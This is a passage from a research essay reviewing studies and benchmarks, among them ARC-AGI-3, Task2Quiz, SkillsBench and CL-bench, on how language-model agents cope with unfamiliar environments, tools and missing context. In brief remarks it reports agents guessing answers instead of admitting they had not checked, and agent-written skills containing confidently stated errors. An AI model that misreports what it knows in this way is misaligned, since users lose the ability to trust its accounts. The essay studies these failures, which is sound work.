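| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
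| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 ran without a reasoning stage and used much of its energy early, trying tiles before gathering information. The other models tended to look around before moving.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the ranking changed with the size of the grid, so that a weaker model could beat a stronger one. Chance could explain much of this change. With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the largest grid is about 1.3 standard errors. The low scores are also hard to attribute to the models alone, because even a perfect player might lose some games through bad luck. By default, only two pieces of the key are in the open, so the player has to get the third from a rule tile or a hidden cell, and a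 rule tile yields a piece at most half the time.

All the difficulties were active at once in these games, so the table does not show which of them hurt performance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka therefore varied one at a time with the others switched off, and some disruptions seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it jumped to another place every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps let it explore without having to travel. But each of these results comes from only five games.

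The game shows that models from late 2025 had trouble when many things were uncertain at once. It is weaker evidence about how models respond to a change in a familiar task, because the models had no chance to master a stable version first. Their instructions also included a warning that observations could be misleading and that the world might change, which a real user might not think to mention.

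### Completing the task without learning the layout

An agent can complete a task by a route that happens to work and learn little about its surroundings on the way. That might go unnoticed until a door that used to be open is locked. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tried to measure this gap with a method they call Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text adventures, with between three and 20 rooms, and gave agents 224 tasks that would take them through as much of each world as possible. Afterwards the agents answered 1,967 questions about where things were, which rooms connected, which key fitted which lock and whether a given box was locked. The models again date from 2025. With their full history in the context window, they scored as follows:

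| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that did best on the tasks got the lowest quiz score, and the model that did worst on the tasks got the highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to whether an agent understands its environment. They also found that larger worlds made the tasks much harder for GLM-4.6 but left its quiz score about the same.

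The scoring may exaggerate this contrast. If an apple is in a locked pantry, an agent that has been inside should answer "in the pantry", but Liu and colleagues expect an agent that never got in to say that the question cannot be answered. This is fair to agents that had no chance to see the apple, but an agent that fails most of its tasks sees less, so it gets a different and possibly easier quiz. Qwen3-32B may have scored well partly for that reason. A separate score for the questions that each agent had enough evidence to answer would be a better test.

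The low scores of the successful agents are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.1 completed more than two thirds of the tasks but answered only 35.9% of the questions about properties, such as whether a box was locked. An agent often has to try the lid to find out, and Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of exploration. Some agents may also have guessed instead of answering that they had not checked. Either habit would be a problem for a tea robot that has to find another way to boil water.

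These results do not contradict the theorem that general agents must have learned a model of their environment, because the theorem assumes a reasonable chance of success at every goal, and GPT-5.1 failed nearly a third of its tasks. In a similar experiment in 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on the turns of taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave valid directions, but they did much worse when the researchers closed a small share of the streets. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes included streets that do not exist.

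### Whether broader training removes the problem

Small models trained on one narrow set of tasks had the steepest losses in these studies. A frontier model has presumably encountered many tools in training, under many different names, and would have had to learn to read their descriptions. On this view, Lv and colleagues learned something about narrow fine-tuning but little about the agents that people use in late 2026.

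Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, provide some support for this reply. They compared models from 2024 on five sets of text-based tasks. One, called Agent-FLAN, had practised household tasks from the first set. Another, AgentRefine, had learned from varied invented scenarios in which an agent makes mistakes and then corrects them. The third was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that Meta had trained on a broad range of material. These are the success rates for the largest versions, which all have 70 billion parameters:

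| Tasks | General model | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 67.2% | 80.5% | 67.2% |
| Instructions in a grid world | 48.2% | 32.1% | 44.6% |
| Science experiments | 42.2% | 5.5% | 17.7% |
| Planning puzzles | 55.0% | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| Text adventures | 25.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

Agent-FLAN did best on the kind of task it had practised and worst on everything else. Fu and colleagues report that merely reordering the list of actions in a household task could disrupt its performance, and that after one wrong action it tended to repeat the mistake whatever the environment returned. Learning from corrected mistakes helped AgentRefine on unfamiliar tasks, just as disturbed examples helped Lv and colleagues' agent. But the general model beat both on all four sets of tasks that neither had practised. GPT-5.6-luna's small number of wrong repairs is consistent with this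 result.

Broad training also makes good results harder to interpret. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's ability to generalise as consistently high performance across varied tasks and environments, especially those that differ from its fine-tuning data. Its example is an agent that has practised booking flights on Delta's website and then has to use Frontier's. If the underlying model had already learned about Frontier's website from its original training data, the agent would pass without adapting to anything new. The customer would still get a ticket, but the result would be no evidence that the agent could handle a website redesigned after the model was trained.

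Narrow fine-tuning explains only part of the loss. Even before Lv and colleagues trained it, the Qwen model lost about 30% of its accuracy when the price tool's name was misleading, and about as much when the lookup tools worked in reverse. It was a weak model, so a stronger one might lose far less. Researchers could test this by giving frontier models the same renamed, misleading and reversed tools and comparing each model's score with its own score on the unchanged ones. There appears to be no published test of this kind on the frontier models of mid or late 2026, nor any repeat of the grid game, Task2Quiz or Fu and colleagues' comparison.

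## How agents fare in environments they have never seen

An agent whose tools have new names still has a task, and usually a description of each tool. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, provides neither. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released it in March 2026. The games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so a player has to find out what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

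ARC Prize keeps most of its games private so that they will be new to an AI system's developers as well as to the system. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, had earlier distinguished novelty to a system from novelty to its developers in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

### The games and their human players

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

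The designers assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They made 25 of the games public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work differently. ARC Prize uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and reserves the rest for a competition.

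The ARC-AGI-3 launch announcement claimed that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two people finished every game. A typical player does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. On the public games, which are the easier ones, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

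### Scoring by actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it uses. Let h be the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, and a the number the agent used. The agent's score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Later levels count for more. The second has twice the weight of the first, the third has three times the weight, and so on. If S_l is the score for level l, with 0 for an unfinished level, the score for a game with n levels is:

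E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Beating the human median on one level can make up for a poor result on another, but not for an unfinished level, because the score E cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished.

Suppose the median person needs 20 actions to finish a level. An agent that needs 40 scores (20/40)² = 25%. One that needs 100 scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops it there because the limit is five times the human median. In a six-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21. An agent that scores 25% on the first level, matches the median on the second and never finishes the third gets (0.25 + 2) / 21, or 10.7%, for the game.

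An agent with a very low score can therefore still have finished a level. An agent that finishes only the first of a game's six levels, at the median human's speed, scores 1/21, or 4.8%, on that game. If it did this in one game out of ten and finished no levels in the others, it would average about 0.5%.

The models did roughly that badly at launch. Published figures for the launch models differ because ARC Prize changed the scoring three weeks later. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original scores, and the April version of the foundation's paper gives the revised ones:

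| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The announcement put "frontier AI" at 0.26%, which matches GPT-5.4's score, although Gemini's was higher. The scoring originally compared agents with the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates both the switch to the median and the higher cap for each level to 14 April. Neither change can lower a given run's score, so something else must have caused GPT-5.4's drop.

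The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between humans and AI "basically p-hacking" because the metric guarantees people a high score and penalizes anything below it. The complaint about the human figure is fair, since more than half of the attempts on the public games failed. But squaring the ratio does not explain the models' low scores. Any level finished within the budget earns at least 4%, so scores this low mean the models finished very few levels.

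### Three ways of failing

The next two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their replays on the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found three common kinds of failure.

In the most common kind of failure, the model noticed what an action did but did not work out what the action was for. The game cd82 has a container that the player can turn and dip in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 had found how to turn the container by its fourth step and how to apply the paint by its sixth. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0%.

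The models also repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for one they already knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or even CoinRun, and this kind of error bears most directly on relevance. GPT-5.5 took the game ls20 for Breakout and scored 0%. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. ARC Prize (2025) describes ls20 as a game in which the player moves around a map with a symbol that must be transformed several times to match another object. A player who believes this is Breakout has reason to track anything that resembles a ball or a paddle, but no reason to compare the symbol with its target.

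Dreyfus questioned how a system would choose the relevant frame among Minsky's frames, and the same difficulty arises in a system that has no written frames. GPT-5.5 could at least switch between interpretations. In the game ar25, it correctly described how one object mirrored another, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi instead of using the mirroring to make a plan.

Guessing from resemblance is often sensible. A robot that treats an odd-looking kettle as a kettle will usually be right. The habit probably does more harm in ARC Prize's games than in everyday settings, because the designers avoided similarities to existing games.

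The third kind of failure followed a success. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus 4.7 kept a version of its old theory, clicking each target to fill it, and never recovered. CoinRun's training levels also allowed agents to succeed after learning the wrong thing. Those agents got no reward in the new levels that could have corrected them, whereas Opus 4.7 could see that its clicks were failing.

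According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including some correct ones, without committing to any. ARC Prize used coding agents to look for these failures and had a person check the findings. The findings are interpretations of what the models wrote, which may not show what determined their actions. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate test mode, because the model returned none in the scored runs.

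### What an agent can remember

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its input, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. Duke University's harness let a model search its record of earlier moves by running Python code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 with this harness and 0.0% without it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

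The Decoder describes this as success in a known game and failure in an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize likewise concludes that an engineered harness does not carry over to games its builders have not seen. These two scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, since neither game was among the three the researchers worked with. The games also differ in difficulty, as six of 12 people finished tr87 but only two of 14 finished bp35. The test does show that, with help, Opus 4.6 could read the grid and win at least one game it had otherwise failed.

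Scores then rose quickly even without a special harness. Alberto's July 2026 commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model, which also finished five public games that no model had finished before. The earliest scores are not strictly comparable with these because ARC Prize reworded the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, inviting models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that retesting six earlier models would have cost too much.

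OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded its model's reasoning after every action. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol again with two settings available to customers through its API. One retained the reasoning between steps, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material when the conversation grew long. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This was nearly three times the 13.3% it had scored on them under official conditions, as reported by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

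With two settings enabled, Sol finished all six levels of cd82, the painting game, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No frontier model on the leaderboard had previously got past the first level. Some apparent failures to combine observations into a rule may therefore have been failures to remember the observations. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, provided that every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark.

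### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these scores on the semi-private games for different amounts of reasoning:

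| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost as well on the lowest effort setting as on the highest when its earlier reasoning was preserved. With only its notes, it generally needed much more effort, although it did better with no effort than with a little, which is hard to explain. One difference is that the Standard harness makes the agent judge both what matters now and which of its conclusions will matter later and so belong in its notes.

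The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions people play under, since people do not forget their reasoning after each move. But ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

Astra also learned the games from little experience. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. However, Astra was far more expensive than the human players. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted.

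### Rules written during play

The notes Astra wrote with the Standard harness show how it kept track of what mattered. In a game called s5i5, it recorded a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms whose lengths it could change. In wa30, it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

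A line like this leaves out nearly all of the 4,096 cells on the screen. Astra had to find out by playing that the player's direction mattered in one game and the length of a coloured bar in another, and it built its own shorthand for the features it found. With another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. In the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for fighting, one to predict the movements of patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

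This is good evidence that an agent can now build a representation of a new context as it goes. The notes come close to being an explicit representation, because they are separate from the model, people can read them, and the Standard harness gives the model no other record of its earlier conclusions. Unlike with Minsky's frames and Cyc's microtheories, Astra did not have to select the right description from a prepared store, because it wrote the notes after it encountered the situation. The learned network still had to judge what to write down.

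The notes cannot fully explain Astra's results, however. Astra did best when the harness also preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether that reasoning has the same form as the notes.

### Small worlds

ARC-AGI-3's games resemble in several ways the micro-worlds that Dreyfus thought early AI's successes were confined to. Everything that matters is on the grid or can be discovered with a few actions. The same action in the same state always has the same effect. Each level has a definite end, and mistakes have no consequences outside the game. ARC Prize says the games have a "tightly bounded scope" and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

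Other researchers' methods take advantage of the fact that the games' rules fit into a short program. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the rules as a program, test the program against what has happened and plan with it. They report a score of 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. However, they reran low-scoring games with Fable 5 and kept the better score, and ARC Prize has not verified the result. Few everyday situations have rules that can be written so briefly.

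A program can also reproduce everything seen so far and still be wrong about the rest of the environment. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that an agent in an unknown environment usually cannot fully verify its model. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes another program-writing system, acknowledges that a program's agreement with past observations does not guarantee that it is right about objects the agent has not yet visited. Its tests cover only games that proceed in separate steps and involve no chance.

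But the small size of these worlds does not explain the improvement, because the games were just as small in March, when the best models scored below 1%. The games also differ from the micro-worlds of the 1960s, where Bobrow, for example, built his own knowledge of algebra stories into the program that solved them. ARC Prize's designers decided which features of each game were relevant too, but they did not build Astra or tell it what those features were.

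Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* that earlier models could fail even in simpler worlds. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B on 50 mazes each, with grids of at most 14 × 14 cells, and did not tell the models what any object did. Some mazes had doors that opened with a key of the same colour. Others had gates that opened when the agent stood on a switch, drawn as a circle, and used the "toggle" action.

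The three models finished six of 150 attempts. They opened 15 doors but flipped only two switches, and they finished none of the 105 attempts that involved a switch and a gate. In 38 of those attempts, the agent stood on a working switch. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models could use a mechanism whose meaning they had already learned, but could not discover a new one by experiment. Opus 4.8 also tended to reason less after moves that changed nothing than after moves that made progress, although a failed move often means the agent has misunderstood something.

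The models may have struggled partly because they had trouble seeing the maze. Guruprasad and colleagues gave the models only pictures, the hardest of the conditions tested. On 15 other mazes, the models finished 27 of 45 attempts when they also had a text description of the current state, compared with five of 45 without it. Adding an explanation of how each mechanism worked did not raise the number above 27. The main experiment included only one unfamiliar mechanism and no human players. Its results are also weak evidence about later models, since Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

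### How new the games were

The games in the semi-private set should have been new to Astra, but their format was not. Anthropic and OpenAI could have trained their models on similar games after ARC Prize published its examples in March. Something like this may have happened with ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned this code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many such puzzles.

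An independent test of Opus 5 gives some support to this suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 in these games, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. It had treated a new game as a familiar one, as GPT-5.5 did with Breakout, but this time the guess was right. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

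Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one genre of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. He argued that only detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks could show how broad the improvement was. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader but smaller gains. The same doubt applies to Astra, and games in a format that no developer had seen would test it better.

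Such a test would still leave out part of the inter-context problem, which concerns an open-ended number of new kinds of situation. ARC Prize's original prompt began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent therefore knows from the start that it is in a new environment with something to discover, and has reason to explore from the first move. The tea robot gets no such message when water starts coming through the ceiling. Its instruction is still to make tea, and it has to notice for itself that something else now matters more.

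## Ways to supply or learn missing context

An agent can get missing context from people or find it out for itself. The tea robot's owner could leave a note about the stopcock, or the robot could explore the kitchen before anyone asks for tea. Researchers have tried both with language-model agents. They have also trained agents to predict how an environment works, and prompted them to describe a problem before solving it. In each method, a person or a learned mechanism must still select the information worth having.

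### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers often write context for agents in a file called AGENTS.md. They keep it in the project's repository (the folder that holds its code), and the harness copies it into the context window. The file typically describes how the code is organised, which tools to use and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

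*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these files help. Four coding agents, all using models from 2025, were given 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted these tasks without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file that a model had generated from the code. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from popular projects, with and without a generated file.

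The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. Generated files lowered it by 2% on the little-known projects and by 0.5% on the popular ones. All three effects could be due to chance. The developers' files outperformed the generated ones in a direct comparison (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so it is only modest evidence that people write better files. Generated files also made the agents 20% to 23% more expensive to run.

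The agents generally followed instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the code were less useful, perhaps because an agent can list the folders itself. Agents that had an overview took just as many steps to reach a file they needed to change. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the repository does not already contain.

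A smaller study with newer models also found no clear benefit. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. But Khatri also examined the attempts that nearly succeeded, and a context file would not have helped with those. In one, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug.

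One project's file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the work took about a quarter less time. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving, but it suggests that a useful entry tells an agent something it could not easily learn from the code.

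The developer decides what goes into the file before knowing the task, so the model still has to work out which lines are relevant.

### Skills written by people and by models

A skill is a folder of instructions for one class of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The agent can open the folder when a task seems to require it, so it does not have to keep every instruction in context. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

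The benefit was largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6). Models have presumably already learned a lot about programming, which may also be why the AGENTS.md files made so little difference. The success rate on one intrusion-detection task rose from 0% to 81.5%.

In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before attempting the task. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills:

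| Agent | Skills written by people | Skills written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Skills written by people were clearly more useful here than those written by agents. Some of the agents' skills contained confidently stated errors. But the agents also failed to find some of the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task, so the losses reflect more than the quality of the writing.

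The average gain from skills written by people probably overestimates the gain in everyday work. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each remaining task came with skills that suited it, so a person had already done much of the selecting. In everyday use, an agent has to choose from whatever library somebody has installed, and public collections already hold about two million skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) makes this criticism of the evidence for skills in general and proposes to compare hand-picked skills with a library, but so far it describes only the design of the test.

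Even hand-picked skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Typically, the skill contained an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have been enough, and no guidance on when to skip it. Minsky's frames had the same weakness, since a stored description is useful only if something determines when it applies. Longer skills did not solve this, as the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7 points, compared with 19 for compact ones.

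### Using the context that is there

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from the right document when it is already in their context window. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that a model could not have memorised, such as the laws of an invented country, an altered technical standard or the manual for an obscure product. They set 1,899 tasks that depended on this material. Ten models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, the success rate was below 1%, so the models were learning something from it.

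In one task, the model was given documentation for the software that runs a fleet of delivery drones. A user wanted drone D-998 to take hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demanded that the model call `force_launch_override()` to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such function. But its safe alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the manual required, and didn't fill in the drone or the sector, both of which the user had given.

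The scoring is strict, so the percentages may understate how good the answers were. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer fails if it misses any of them. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 17% of tasks (0.9^16.6). The average model could therefore have got most details right, though that might not be enough for a drone carrying hazardous goods.

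Most failed answers ignored or misapplied something in the material, and many did both. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the tasks' requirements to the task or its material, most of them to explicit statements. Twelve methods for helping models use such material gave only limited gains over supplying all of it at once. These results show that a person can select the right material and still not get the right action, though newer models may do much better.

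### Adapting to an unfamiliar website

The agent can also gather context from the environment it is working in. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to book a flight on a website it has never seen. The agent may look for a "Search" button when the site calls it "Go". It may also expect "Go" to show flights when the button opens a calendar first. The paper proposes a different method for each problem.

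The first method learns a small vector that shifts the model towards the site's own vocabulary. Near the end of its calculation, a language model multiplies its internal vectors, H, by a table of numbers, W, to get a score for every possible next token. The method adds a vector δ just before this step:

scores = (H + δ)Wᵀ = HWᵀ + δWᵀ

It sets δ as follows:

1. At the start of a task, every number in δ is zero.
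2. The model reads its instructions, the current page and its earlier actions. The method measures how badly the model predicts each token of this text from the ones before it. Call this error L.
3. It adjusts δ a little in the direction that reduces the error: δ_new = δ_old − η∇L, where η sets the size of the adjustment.
4. The model chooses its next action with the new δ, and the process repeats until the task ends. Then δ returns to zero.

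Suppose "Search" scores 2 and "Go" scores 1. If these were the only options, softmax would give "Search" a probability of 73%. Learning to predict the page, which doesn't require anyone to label the right button, might add 1.5 to the score of "Go" because that word appears on the page. "Go" would then have a probability of 62%.

The term δWᵀ does not depend on H, so at any given step it adds the same amount to a token's score wherever the token might appear. The vector can therefore make the site's words more likely, but it cannot represent when each one is appropriate, which is left to the rest of the model.

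The gains were correspondingly small. The success rate of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, rose from 17% to 18% on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, map and programming sites. It rose from 18.5% to 20% on a test of calling functions, and from 21.6% to 25.2% in simulated airline customer service. But making one adjustment per step added only about 3% to the running time.

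The second method sends an agent to explore before any user arrives:

1. A model reads a general description of the site and invents ten visitors with different aims. One might be a first-time user who wants to see what happens if she searches without choosing a date.
2. An agent plays each visitor and tries actions it has not tried before. After each one, a model writes down what changed, for example that "Go" opens a calendar.
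3. Another model removes rules that are trivial or repeated.
4. The remaining rules go into the context window for every later task on that site.

This improved GPT-4o mini's success rate on WebArena from 12% to 18%, and Qwen's from 17% to 20%. On the function-calling test, GPT-4.1 improved from 55.5% to 64%. The paper emphasises GPT-4.1's jump from 2% to 23% on WebArena tasks that involve several sites, but there were only 48 of those, so this means about ten more successes. GPT-4.1 did worse with the rules on three of the five individual sites. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 improved overall from 30% to 35%, but weighting the results for each site by the number of tasks gives about 34% and 35%. The smaller models' results have no such discrepancy.

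GPT-4o mini did as well with rules from its own exploration as with rules from the stronger GPT-4.1. This seems to conflict with the poor results of self-written skills. The likely reason for the difference is that the exploring agent had seen what the buttons did, so its notes contained facts that were new to the model. An agent that writes a skill before starting work has little information beyond its training and the task description, so, as in the office with the unmarked messages, one relevant observation can help it more than further thought.

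Models make all the judgements of relevance here before anyone has set a task, so a rule that looks trivial during the clean-up might matter to a later user. Exploration also uses about seven million tokens per site, and on a live travel site the agent could book a flight by accident. Exploration works best when the environment doesn't change afterwards. A robot that had tried every switch in a kitchen would have learned how the kettle works, but it would have no rule about a pipe that burst a month later.

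### Learning to predict before learning to win

Reinforcement learning ought to help an agent in a new environment, because the agent can practise there. Another team, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that practice can also narrow what it tries. They used two measures:

- Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt at each problem, which the paper describes as the model's most probable attempt
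- Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k = 8 in most of their tests

An agent with a 20% chance of solving each of ten puzzles on any attempt would have a Pass@1 of 20% and, if its attempts were independent, a Pass@8 of 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A second agent that always solved the same three puzzles and never solved the others would score 30% on both measures. The second agent would do better with one attempt, but more attempts wouldn't help it because it keeps doing the same thing. Training that rewards the average result would still favour it.

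The researchers saw a similar change in small language models that practised unfamiliar games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. In FrozenLake, the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after different kinds of training:

| Training | Sokoban Pass@1 | Sokoban Pass@8 | FrozenLake Pass@1 | FrozenLake Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
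| None | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 30.7% |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 75.0% |

Ordinary training raised Pass@1 but often lowered Pass@8, a pattern the researchers call exploration collapse. Pass@8 fell for all four trained models in FrozenLake but rose for two of them in Sokoban. Both measures rose in a household simulator and a shopping site, whose ordinary English is closer to what the models had learned from.

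The researchers blame a poor grasp of the environment. A Sokoban board is given to the model as rows of symbols, and the 1.5B model was very poor at predicting these rows. Its perplexity, a measure of how hard the rows were to predict, was 164, whereas guessing evenly among the seven possible symbols would give 7.

Their remedy, SPA, has three steps:

1. They add a sentence to each board that gives the coordinates of the important objects, such as the player, the boxes and the targets.
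2. The model plays the game. Before each action it describes the board and predicts how the board will look afterwards. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true boards from the game's software, then fine-tune the model on the corrected records.
3. The model goes through ordinary reinforcement learning.

The table shows that coordinates alone account for most of the improvement in Sokoban's Pass@1, while in FrozenLake most of it comes from learning to predict. The corrections were essential. A model trained on its own uncorrected descriptions reached only 39.2% in Sokoban, which is worse than with coordinates and no prediction training. Learning collapsed when the researchers supplied random coordinates in the same format.

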